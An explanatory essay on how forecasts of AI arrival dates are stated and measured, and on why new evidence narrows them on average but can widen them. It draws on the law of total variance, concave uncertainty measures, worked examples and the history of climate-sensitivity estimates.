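# When new evidence should widen, not narrow, forecasts of AI arrival dates

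## How arrival-date forecasts are stated and how their width is measured

The public usually hears forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence as a single year by which AI will reach some milestone, such as writing all of a company's software or matching the best human experts. A careful forecast of this kind summarises a probability distribution over the dates when the milestone might arrive. Governments, researchers and funders use such forecasts to judge how soon laws and safety measures need to be ready, so the spread of the distribution matters to them as well as its centre.

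Around New Year 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether to expect its forecast to be less uncertain once the 2026 data were in, and by how much. The project is a research group that publishes forecasts of AI arrival dates and revises them every few months. One of its forecasters replied that uncertainty should fall on average but "could easily go up". Both claims are right, although the first is a theorem only for some measures of uncertainty. For forecasts of this shape, the common measures disagree more often than one might expect.

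### One distribution, several headline numbers

An arrival-date distribution gives a forecaster's probability for each date on which a stated AI milestone might arrive. Plotted by year, it typically rises quickly to a peak and then declines slowly, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could take many decades. The slow decline is called the right tail, and a long one makes the distribution skewed.

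People usually summarise such a curve by its mode, median or 80% interval. The mode is the most likely single year, and the median is the date with a 50% chance of earlier arrival. The 80% interval runs from the date with a 10% chance of earlier arrival to the date with a 90% chance. The mode and median are both in the middle of this interval on a symmetric bell curve, but can be far from the middle on a skewed one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Its most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to quoting the median alone because almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like three to five.

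Press reports have already mixed up these summaries. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with runaway AI progress in 2027, which was close to the authors' most likely year and earlier than their medians. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a date from the new model and reported the difference as a delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them in January 2026. The forecasters had moved to later dates, but part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics.

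The new model's date was the output with every input set to its median value, so it was not a median either. The median of many simulated runs with randomly drawn inputs can differ a good deal from that output. For example, suppose a milestone needs two independent steps, one after the other, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each step's median is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time, and the median total is eleven years.

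### Four measures of width

Write T for the number of years until arrival and μ for its mean. Four measures of width are in common use:

- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, E[(T − μ)²]. Its unit is squared years.
- The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings the unit back to years. It always ranks two forecasts the same way as the variance.
- The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of year i. Its unit is the bit, and it is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out the year.
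- The width of the 80% interval is the 90th percentile minus the 10th.

These three invented forecasts all have a mean of 5.5 years. The "long-tailed" one gives 23% to each of the next four years and 8% to year 40. The "even" one gives 10% to each of the next ten years. The "two-date" one gives 50% to year 1 and 50% to year 10. The 80% interval runs from the first year by which the cumulative chance reaches 10% to the first year by which it reaches 90%.

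| Forecast | Variance (years²) | Standard deviation (years) | Entropy (bits) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed | 104.7 | 10.2 | 2.24 | year 1 to year 4 |
| Even | 8.3 | 2.9 | 3.32 | year 1 to year 9 |
| Two-date | 20.3 | 4.5 | 1.00 | year 1 to year 10 |

The long-tailed forecast is the widest by variance, the even forecast by entropy, and the two-date forecast by the 80% interval. All three results are correct because each measure defines width differently. Variance gives great weight to remote dates because it squares their distance from the mean. Entropy does not depend on the distance between dates, so the two-date forecast would have the same entropy if its dates were a thousand years apart. The 80% interval depends only on where two percentiles fall.

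The skewed forecast matters more because real forecasts look more like it. Moving its late 8% from year 40 to year 80 more than quadruples the variance but leaves the entropy and the 80% interval unchanged. If the late date instead stays at year 40 and its share rises from 8% to 12%, with one point taken from each of the first four years, the 90th percentile moves from year 4 to year 40 and the 80% interval widens from three years to 39. A modest shift of probability into the right tail can therefore leave the 80% interval unchanged or widen it greatly, depending on how close the tail already was to holding 10%.

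If there is any chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean is infinite and the variance has no finite value, so a forecaster who uses variance must either set a last date or assume that the milestone eventually arrives. Percentiles up to the 90th remain usable as long as the chance of "never" stays below 10%. Entropy can include "never" as one more outcome, but it depends on the size of the time slots. Splitting each year evenly into months adds about 3.6 bits without changing anyone's beliefs.

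### Width in years and width in proportion

Except for entropy, the measures above express width in calendar time. One can also measure width relative to the time remaining, for instance by dividing the late end of the 80% interval by the early end, or by taking the standard deviation of the logarithm of T.

The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same forecasts. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's interval runs from about one year away to about 25. Ord's own interval, for a somewhat different milestone, runs from three years away to 100. Measured in years, Ord's is about four times as wide (97 years against 24). The ratio of the late end to the early end is about 33 for Ord and 25 for Kokotajlo, a small difference given how rough such numbers are. Ord similarly observes that three 2023 forecasts for the automation of remote work, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, had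 medians that were far apart but curves with the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently".

A forecast stretches when the forecaster learns that progress is slower than assumed. Suppose the 80% interval runs from two to 20 years away, and it turns out that everything will take twice as long. The interval becomes four to 40 years. Its calendar width doubles from 18 years to 36 and the variance quadruples, but the ratio of its endpoints stays at ten. A legislature deciding how long a rule must last now faces more uncertainty, because the milestone could fall within a wider range of years, though the forecaster arguably understands AI progress no less well than before.

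Proportional width changes as time passes, even if the forecast dates stay the same. After a year, the interval of two to 20 years becomes one to 19, and the ratio between its ends nearly doubles, from 10 to 19. A fair comparison of proportional widths before and after some evidence therefore has to count from the same day both times.

### From evidence to dates

The prior is the distribution a forecaster holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each date is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of seeing that evidence if the date were the true one, rescaled so that the results sum to one. For example, the even forecast puts 10% on each of ten years. If the first year ends without an arrival, the probability of year 1 drops to zero and that of each of the other nine years rises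 to about 11%, because this observation is impossible if year 1 was the true date and certain otherwise.

The same calculation gives the hazard rate, the chance that the milestone arrives in the next short period given that it has not arrived yet. For the even forecast, the hazard rate is 10% in the first year, 11% in the second and 100% in the tenth. For the long-tailed forecast, it rises from 23% in year 1 to 74% in year 4, then falls to zero and stays there until year 40. A forecaster may well find it more natural to start with a hazard rate ("a 5% chance each year") and derive the dates from it.

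Most detailed models of AI progress derive dates from another quantity, most commonly effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation, and better algorithms make each unit ten times as effective, effective compute grows a hundredfold. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors likewise converted algorithmic progress into extra training compute. Her report estimated the computation needed to train a human-level AI by comparison with the brain. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude. The time to a milestone is then roughly the orders of magnitude still needed divided by the number gained per year.

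The hard part is estimating how many are still needed, and many forecasters have relied on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, to do this. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software and research tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon therefore has even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly says this does not mean the system can work alone for two hours.

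Any statement about horizons has to include the success rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, although both doubled at nearly the same pace, about every 204 and 207 days. The kind of task matters even more. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. METR also wrote that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were wider for the newest models at the time. Because the error is proportional, it grows in hours as horizons lengthen.

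### The milestone has to stay fixed

Readers can interpret these widths only if the forecaster has specified which milestone the forecast is for. Three milestones from the AI Futures Project recur in the debate.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as existing when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To meet this definition in the group's model, an AI placed in the present day with 5% of the company's computing power must get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without any AI.

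A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also be good at judging which experiments to run and how to interpret the results, a skill the group calls research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human specialists at virtually all kinds of mental work. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

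These definitions are more careful than most, but they are still open to dispute. Readers objected to the AI Futures Project that the AC test rests on a choice no company will actually face, and that "virtually all" is too vague because the last few percent of tasks may be much harder than the rest. One of the forecasters acknowledged the AC milestone's weaknesses and asked for a better idea. Team members also differed on what AC requires. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median guess was an 80% time horizon of one year, while Eli Lifland's was 125 years. The gap partly reflects different views of how reliable an AC has to be and how to count the hours when many people share a task.

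Changing the definition of a milestone can move a forecast a long way without any new evidence. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, though one might expect the two dates to be close. The AI Futures Project changed its headline coding milestone from Superhuman Coder to Automated Coder (AC) at the end of 2025. Superhuman Coder required the output of a company whose coders were all as good as its best, worked 30 times as fast, and had 30 copies of each. AC drops those multiples, so it should come sooner on any view of AI progress. Comparing an old Superhuman Coder date with a new AC date would therefore make the group seem to have become more optimistic about the speed of progress than it had.

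Conditions attached to a forecast work in the same way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) state in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast that also allows for a government-imposed pause will have more probability in its right tail and will be wider by most measures, even if its author agrees with them on every technical point.

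Some vagueness will remain however the threshold is worded, and no benchmark result will remove it. Ord compares the approach to human-level AI to a hike up into a cloud, which has a clear outline from the valley but no clear edge once the mist begins to thicken. If reasonable people could disagree by two years about when a threshold was crossed, that disagreement hardly matters to a forecast centred 30 years away, but it is a large share of the total width of one centred three years away.

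## Why evidence narrows a forecast on average, and where that rule stops

Before next year's data arrive, a forecaster can list the possible results, give each a probability, and work out the posterior each would lead to. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed this method, called preposterior analysis, in a 1961 book on decision theory to judge whether information is worth gathering. Chávez and Henrion (1994), in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*, apply it to large simulation models. They mainly use the distribution of the posterior mean, which gives the forecaster's present probabilities for where the mean will end up.

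The possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the results that lead to them, must average to the prior. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and thinks next year's data will leave that chance at either 20% or 50%. The 50% outcome must then have a probability of one third, because only that weight makes the average 30%. A forecaster who expects the chance to rise on average should raise it today. The rule that evidence narrows a forecast on average follows from this condition.

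### The law of total variance

As before, T is the number of years until arrival and μ is its prior mean. For each possible result e, let mₑ be the posterior mean and Vₑ the posterior variance. The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean, so after result e the average of T² is Vₑ + mₑ². Averaging over all results, weighted by their probabilities, gives the value of E[T²] under the prior:

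E[T²] = E[Vₑ] + E[mₑ²]

The posterior means average to μ, because the posteriors average to the prior. Subtracting μ² from both sides leaves the prior variance on the left. On the right it leaves the expected posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior mean:

Var(T) = E[Vₑ] + Var(mₑ)

This is the law of total variance. The last term cannot be negative, so the expected posterior variance cannot exceed the prior variance. The two are equal only if no possible result would move the mean.

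The law applies at every step of a series of observations. *Distill-Belief* (2026), a paper on locating the source of a physical field from successive measurements, relies on this when it uses the shrinking spread to decide when to stop measuring. It also warns that a single measurement can occasionally increase the spread.

The law also links how much a forecast narrows to how much its mean moves. *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion* (2026), which combines trial data with observational data, points out that the variance removed equals the variance of the shift in the posterior mean. If a forecaster has a standard deviation of eight years and expects next year's data to reduce it to four, the variance would fall from 64 to 16. The forecaster must then expect the mean to move about seven years (the square root of 48) earlier or later. They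 can't consistently expect a much narrower forecast next December with roughly the same central date.

Even unlimited indirect evidence can remove only part of the variance. In the same paper's model, if the link between the observational data and the trial quantity has a strength of one half, at least three quarters of the variance remains no matter how much observational data is collected. Benchmark scores are arguably similar indirect evidence about arrival dates. If a forecaster's beliefs about future scores and the arrival date follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of one half, learning the scores exactly would reduce the standard deviation of the date by only 13%.

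### When every result narrows

In one textbook case the forecast narrows whatever the result. The prior is a normal, bell-shaped curve, and the evidence is a reading of the true date with normal noise of known size. The reciprocals of the variances then add up:

1/posterior variance = 1/prior variance + 1/noise variance

Suppose the prior has a mean of 2034 and a standard deviation of six years, and the noise has a standard deviation of eight. The posterior standard deviation is then 4.8 years, whatever the reading. A reading of 2034 leaves the mean where it was, and a reading of 2054 moves it to about 2041. *BAM* (2022) derives a formula for the posterior variance after any number of readings, and the formula does not include their values. Cook (2026) explains in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* that an unlikely reading pulls the mean further than an expected one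 but changes the variance by the same amount.

I suspect a good deal of intuition about evidence comes from this case, and some methods build it in.

 

Chávez and Henrion describe a source of partial information by a single number, the ratio of prior to posterior variance, which requires a normal distribution. A modeller who described "next year's AI data" this way would be assuming that no result could widen the forecast.

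Arrival-date distributions are usually skewed, and skew is enough to break the pattern. Suppose the logarithm of T, rather than T itself, is normally distributed, and the forecast has a median wait of ten years and an 80% interval from 4.6 to 21.6 years. Then a noisy result arrives that, taken alone, would suggest a wait of 30 years. If the noise has the same relative size as in the previous example, the median moves to about 15 years and the interval to between 8.0 and 27.5 years. The ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end falls from 4.7 to 3.4, so the forecast has narrowed proportionally, as it would after any result. But in calendar time the interval has widened from 17 years to 19, and the standard deviation has risen from 7.9 years to 8.5. Before seeing the result, the forecaster would put the chance of it raising the standard deviation at just under one in five.

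### A slow-looking year

A forecast can widen much more when the forecaster is unsure which of two accounts of AI progress is right. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a fast account, in which the arrival date has a mean of 2029 and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and a 20% chance to a slow account, with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of eight years. The overall mean is 2032.2 and the standard deviation is 7.5 years.

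By the end of next year, progress has a 20% chance of looking slow in the fast world and a 70% chance in the slow one. Whether it looks slow gives no information about the date beyond helping to show which world we are in. The overall chance that it looks slow is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 30%. If it does, the probability of the slow world rises from 20% to 0.14/0.30, or 47%.

| | Probability of this result | Chance of slow world | Mean date | Standard deviation (years) | Variance (years²) |
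|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | | 20% | 2032.2 | 7.5 | 55.6 |
| After a slow-looking year | 30% | 47% | 2036.5 | 9.7 | 94.8 |
| After any other year | 70% | 9% | 2030.4 | 5.3 | 27.6 |

The expected posterior variance is 0.3 × 94.8 + 0.7 × 27.6, or 47.8. This is 7.8 less than the prior variance, and the difference equals the variance of the posterior mean, as the law of total variance requires. The forecaster should expect the evidence to reduce their uncertainty on average, but there is a 30% chance that it will increase it considerably.

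The variance rises after a slow-looking year for two reasons. The part that comes from uncertainty within each world grows from 14.6 to 31.1 because the slow world, whose dates are more spread out, now has more weight. The part that comes from not knowing which world is real grows from 41.0 to 63.7 because a 53 to 47 split leaves that question more open than an 80 to 20 split.

More evidence of the same kind would make the slow world more likely but would not bring the forecast back to its original width. After a second independent and equally reliable indicator of slow progress, the chance of the slow world would be 75% and the standard deviation 9.8 years. After a third, they would be 91% and 8.9 years. Even proof that the world is slow would leave a standard deviation of 8 years, compared with 7.5 at the start. In this example, any result that makes the slow world more likely leaves the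 forecast wider than it was at the start.

### How surprising does a widening result have to be?

In *Uncertainty and the Conditional Variance* (2010), Chen, van Eeden and Zidek examine when information raises a variance. In their examples, this happens when the information conflicts with a feature of a model that the forecaster confidently believed. The examples give most of the probability to a component with a small spread and the rest to one with a large spread. In a comment on Cook's post, Jonathan Rougier gives an extreme version with shares of 99% and 1%, where an observation pointing to the 1% component comes as a shock. The slow-looking year is a milder version, since a result with a 30% probability is hardly a shock.

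Another comment on the same post gives the more general rule that weak evidence raises the variance when it moves the mean towards the longer tail. Suppose a result multiplies the probability of each arrival date T by a factor proportional to exp(εT), for some small positive ε, so that later dates become slightly more likely. The mean μ then rises by about ε times the variance, and the variance changes by about ε times the third central moment, E[(T − μ)³], which is positive when the right tail is the longer one. A typical arrival-date forecast has a longer right tail, so weak evidence of slower progress widens it and weak evidence of faster progress narrows it. The same evidence would barely change the variance of a symmetric forecast.

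The pattern also appears in the test results from which forecasters try to infer dates. Suppose an evaluator believes, with the weight of ten observations, that an AI system solves about 10% of one kind of task (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9). The standard deviation of the success rate is 9.0 percentage points. One success raises the standard deviation to 11.1 points, and one failure lowers it to 8.3. The success widens the distribution because the evaluator's narrow range depended on the rate being close to zero.

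In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of model to predict how AI systems will do on new benchmarks from at most 31 observed outcomes. They show that one more outcome reduces the expected variance by an exact fraction, here one eleventh, although the realised variance can increase. Cook proves, in the proof-checking language Lean, that a success always lowers the variance if the average odds against it were no worse than two to one.

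Several observations together can also widen a distribution. In a comment on *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011), a reader treats every success rate as equally likely at first. After three successes, the variance is 2/75. After three failures follow, it rises slightly to 2/72, even though the sample has doubled.

New evidence routinely widens uncertainty about how often an event happens. Cook (2026) finds in *Posterior variance* that, in a standard model for such rates, the variance of the estimated rate jumps each time an event occurs and declines between events. A forecaster who used this model to track the rate of major algorithmic advances would become less certain of the rate, in absolute terms, with each new advance.

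### From variance to every concave measure

The average rule also holds for measures other than variance. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure based on entropy for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. In 1962 the statistician Morris DeGroot extended the idea to a class of measures.

The class consists of the concave ones. Take any two distributions, p and q, and blend them by giving weight λ to p and 1 − λ to q. A measure of uncertainty H is concave if the blend is always at least as uncertain as the weighted average of its parts:

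H(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≥ λH(p) + (1 − λ)H(q)

The prior is an average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the results. If the uncertainty measure H is concave, the prior's uncertainty is therefore at least the average uncertainty of the posteriors, using the same weights. The proof requires no assumptions about bell curves, noise or skew.

In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot gives three examples: variance, entropy, and the probability of being wrong when one names the single most likely value. The standard deviation also belongs to the class, because the square root of a non-negative concave measure is concave. In the two-world example, the standard deviation falls from 7.5 years to an average of 6.6. The entropy over which world is the real one starts at 0.72 bits, then rises to 1.00 after a slow-looking year or falls to 0.42 otherwise, for an average of 0.59.

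The rule holds exactly when the measure of uncertainty is concave. If a measure is not concave, some blend of forecasts is less uncertain by that measure than its parts are on average. For a forecaster who starts with that blend and then learns which part is correct, measured uncertainty will rise on average. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision problem. They show that the valid measures are exactly the concave ones that equal zero under certainty.

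DeGroot also argues that a result that spreads out the posterior does not contain negative information. Such a result shows that the prior was probably concentrated in the wrong place. DeGroot measures the information in a result by how much better the forecaster's new best decision is than the old one, judged by the posterior. When the task is to name a date and the penalty is the squared error, this equals the squared difference between the prior and posterior means.

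By this measure, the slow-looking year, which widens the forecast, provides 18.2 squared years of information, more than five times the 3.3 provided by the result that narrows it. The probability-weighted average of the two figures is 7.8, which equals the expected fall in variance.

### Why the 80% interval is different

The 80% interval is probably the most common way to state the width of an arrival forecast, and its width is not concave. Suppose a forecaster puts 92% on 2028 and 8% on 2060. The 10th and 90th percentiles are both 2028, so the interval has zero width. The forecaster then looks for a signal that is certain to appear if the true date is 2060 and has a 46% chance of appearing if it is 2028, which makes its overall chance about 50%. If the signal appears, the probability of 2060 rises to about 16%, which moves the 90th percentile to 2060 and widens the interval to 32 years.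 If it does not appear, 2060 is ruled out and the width stays at zero.

The signal is expected to widen the interval from zero to 16 years, even though the expected variance falls from 75.4 to 68.8 and the expected entropy falls from 0.40 bits to 0.32. The forecaster will learn something useful whichever way the signal turns out. The expected width rises because the interval excluded the very late date when its chance was 8%, but will extend to that date if the chance passes 10%.

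Smooth curves behave the same way. Suppose each world in the earlier example has a bell-shaped curve, but the slow world starts at 8% instead of 20%. A signal that either doubles this share or removes it widens the 80% interval from about five years to an average of nine and a half. With the original 20% share and the original signal, the interval narrows from about 18 years to an average of 10.5, because it already included the late dates. Evidence is therefore especially likely to widen the interval on average when a forecaster gives a late scenario slightly less than a 10% chance.

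The interval score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, repairs the interval by adding a penalty for the dates it leaves out. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the true date misses the interval. Before the signal, the best choice is the interval containing only 2028, with an expected score of 25.6 years (8% × 10 × 32). Afterwards, the lowest expected score is either 32 or zero, for an average of 16. The lowest expected score is concave in the forecast probabilities, so no evidence can raise it on average.

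Frankel and Kamenica's result implies that no decision problem has a loss from uncertainty equal to the width of the 80% interval. A planner who sees that interval widen should therefore check how the probabilities of the dates that matter for the plan have changed before concluding that planning has become harder.

### Other places where the rule stops

If the prior variance is infinite, the law of total variance does not establish that evidence narrows the forecast on average. Any chance that the milestone never arrives makes the variance infinite, and a heavy right tail can do so even if arrival is certain. This happens if doubling the wait never cuts the chance of still waiting by more than a factor of four. For example, a forecaster has an infinite variance if they give a 10% chance to a wait of more than 25 years, 2.5% to more than 50, about 0.6% to more than 100, and so on without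 end. The variance may stay infinite whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Setting a last date makes the variance finite, but the variance can then depend mostly on which date is chosen. Suppose 98% of the probability is on year 10 and 2% is on the last date. The standard deviation is about 13 years if the last date is year 100, and 139 years if it is year 1,000. Entropy is often a better measure of uncertainty for such forecasts because it ignores how far apart the dates are.

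The average also has to cover every possible result, including the arrival of AI, which reduces the variance to zero. If a forecaster considers only the futures in which AI has not arrived, the variance can rise on average without any inconsistency.

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the models the forecaster has listed, so evidence that forces the forecaster to add a model can widen the forecast by any amount. For forecasters who express their uncertainty as a set of distributions instead of a single one, additional information can also widen the range of probabilities. Grunwald and Halpern call this dilation in *When Ignorance is Bliss*.

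The rule also covers only a forecaster's own expectation about their own forecast, and an outsider can expect something else without contradiction. Suppose a colleague gives the slow world a 60% chance, while the original forecaster gave it 20%. The colleague puts the chance of a slow-looking year at 50%, and therefore expects the forecaster's variance to rise from 55.6 to 61.2. If the world really is slow, the forecaster's variance after one year's data will average 74.6. A confident forecaster who is wrong will tend to become less certain as the data come in, and well-informed critics can predict this.

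### What an inconsistent forecaster should change

Outside these limits, a forecaster who expects the variance to rise on average is inconsistent, but one who thinks it will probably rise may not be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the later of two dates ten years apart, and thinks the next result has a 60% chance of raising that chance to 30% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 5%. The variance starts at 16 and will probably rise to 21, but it may fall to 4.75, and the weighted average is 14.5.

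If a forecaster expects the variance to be higher, on average, after new evidence than it is now, the usual remedy is to widen the forecast immediately. For example, a forecaster with a standard deviation of five years today might see an even chance that next December's forecast will have a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of five years, or a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of nine. These two posteriors have an average variance of 53, and the variance of their means is 25. Together they imply a variance of 78 today, or a standard deviation of 8.8 years. If the forecaster believes these predictions about next December, the present forecast is much too narrow.

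Inconsistency is harder to detect from a published record, because one wide posterior doesn't prove it. Frankel and Kamenica discuss a test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin that uses a series of revisions. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, the squared changes in a consistent forecaster's probability must add up, on average, to the initial uncertainty p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is the starting probability. Starting from 50%, that total is 0.25. A forecaster who moved by 20 percentage points every month for two years would accumulate 0.96, nearly four times as much. That would strongly suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news, whether the forecast ended up wider or narrower.

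## Climate sensitivity: a range that widened as research advanced

Climate scientists have a long public record of estimating equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles, and their range did not shrink as evidence grew. In 2013 the leading international assessment gave a wider range than it had six years earlier. The same year, four researchers published a general account of how better knowledge can widen a probability distribution, an effect they called "disconcerting learning".

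### The published range from 1979 to 2021

In July 1979 a study group of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, spent five days reviewing climate models. The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5°C of warming for a doubling of atmospheric CO₂. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, the group's report, allowed for errors beyond that spread and estimated the warming at "near 3°C with a probable error of ±1.5°C". It did not attach a probability to the resulting range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. If the group meant "probable error" in its traditional statistical sense, the range covers only the middle half of the distribution.

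In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gave a "likely" range (at least 66% probability) of 2 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity. In 2013, it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C and kept the top at 4.5°C. It also judged values below 1°C extremely unlikely (at most 5%) and values above 6°C very unlikely (at most 10%).

In 2020 a team of 25 researchers led by Steven Sherwood published a new assessment. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) gives its main result as 2.6 to 3.9°C. After testing how much the result changed under different assumptions, the team gave a likely range of 2.3 to 4.5°C and a very likely range of 2.0 to 5.7°C (Gavin, 2020, *Climate Sensitivity*, on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate). The IPCC's 2021 report roughly followed the main result,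 with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

| Assessment | Range (°C) | Stated probability | Width (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | none | 3.0 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2.0 to 4.5 | at least 66% | 2.5 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | at least 66% | 3.0 |
| Sherwood's team, 2020, main result | 2.6 to 3.9 | 66% | 1.3 |
| Sherwood's team, 2020, with tests | 2.3 to 4.5 | at least 66% | 2.2 |
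| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4.0 | at least 66% | 1.5 |

These widths are only roughly comparable. A probability of "at least 66%" could mean 70% or 85%, and a different panel of authors wrote each report. The half-degree widening in 2013 was a collective judgement, so it is weaker evidence about how learning works than it would be if one forecaster had made the same change by applying Bayes' rule.

### Why the range widened in 2013

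Around 2000, researchers began to estimate sensitivity from recorded warming. They compared the rise in temperature with the change in the Earth's energy balance that had caused it, known as the forcing. These estimates tended to be lower than those based on climate models and ancient climates.

Gavin says the range widened because nobody in 2013 could explain the mismatch in numbers. The IPCC declined to name a best estimate because the lines of evidence were inconsistent. It attributed the new range to better understanding, a longer temperature record and new estimates of the forcing. More data had made low values more plausible without making high values less plausible.

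Researchers later found most of the explanation. The pattern of ocean warming affects clouds, which affect how much heat escapes to space, and the oceans had not warmed in the pattern that scientists expect in the long run. Aerosols, the fine particles that offset part of the warming, also affect the climate somewhat differently from greenhouse gases. Once researchers allowed for both, the historical record was no longer evidence for a low sensitivity.

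### Why the upper tail is long

The top of the range has been harder to bring down than the bottom, and the reason is partly arithmetic. Let F be the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre. Let λ be the additional heat the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming. Warming stops when the two balance, so

sensitivity = F / λ

The value of λ depends on feedbacks. For example, a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and lowers λ. Clouds can raise or lower λ and are the hardest feedback to estimate.

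Dividing by an uncertain number skews the result. If λ is 1.33, the sensitivity is 3°C. Raising λ by 0.5 lowers the sensitivity by 0.8°C, to 2.2°C, but lowering λ by 0.5 raises it by 1.8°C, to 4.8°C. A symmetric distribution for λ therefore gives a sensitivity distribution with a long upper tail.

A measurement can then reduce uncertainty about λ while increasing uncertainty about sensitivity. Suppose a scientist's prior for λ is a normal distribution with a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives an 80% interval for sensitivity of 2.3 to 4.2°C. The scientist then measures λ with an error whose standard deviation is 0.4 and gets 0.6. The chance of a result that low or lower was about 7%. The standard deviation of λ falls to 0.24, but the interval for sensitivity shifts to 2.9 to 5.3°C, about a quarter wider than before. An equally surprising high result would have cut the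 original width almost in half. Before the measurement, the chance of a result low enough to widen the interval was about one in five.

The widening can also last a long time. If every later measurement was also 0.6, the interval would keep widening until the fourth, and the scientist would need 27 of them to make it narrower than it was at the start.

### Surprising but inconclusive evidence

Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013), in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, define disconcerting learning as a gain in knowledge that increases the spread of the distribution. They modeled learning probabilistically as a series of steps to examine when a step has this effect. In their conclusions, which the climatologist Curry reprints in *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty*, they name two conditions: the new evidence is surprising but inconclusive,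 and the distribution is asymmetric or has heavy tails.

An invented example shows the effect of each condition. The prior is symmetric and mixes two normal curves centred on zero: a narrow one with 90% of the weight and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a broad one with 10% of the weight and a standard deviation of 3. Its overall standard deviation is 1.06. The example then adds a measurement whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.

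| Measurement | Weight of broad curve afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.28 |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 0.95 |

A measurement of 0 matches the forecaster's expectation and narrows the distribution. A measurement of 3 is surprising but barely plausible under the narrow curve, so it widens the distribution by leaving the forecaster nearly evenly split between two accounts, as after the slow-looking year. A measurement of 7 is far more surprising, but it narrows the distribution because it nearly rules out the narrow curve. To widen the distribution, a result must cast serious doubt on the old view without being strong enough to replace it.

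The prior in this example is symmetric, so heavy tails are enough for a measurement to widen the distribution without skew. If the prior were a single normal curve, every measurement would narrow the distribution, as in the textbook case.

Hannart and colleagues argue that knowledge of climate sensitivity at the time met their conditions, mainly because its distribution was so lopsided. They illustrate this with a simple energy-balance model and conclude that uncertainty was prone to stay high or rise even if research went well. They also found that where disconcerting learning is likely, the future width of the range is hard to predict. A forecaster in that position should be wary of promising that next year's range will be narrower by a particular amount.

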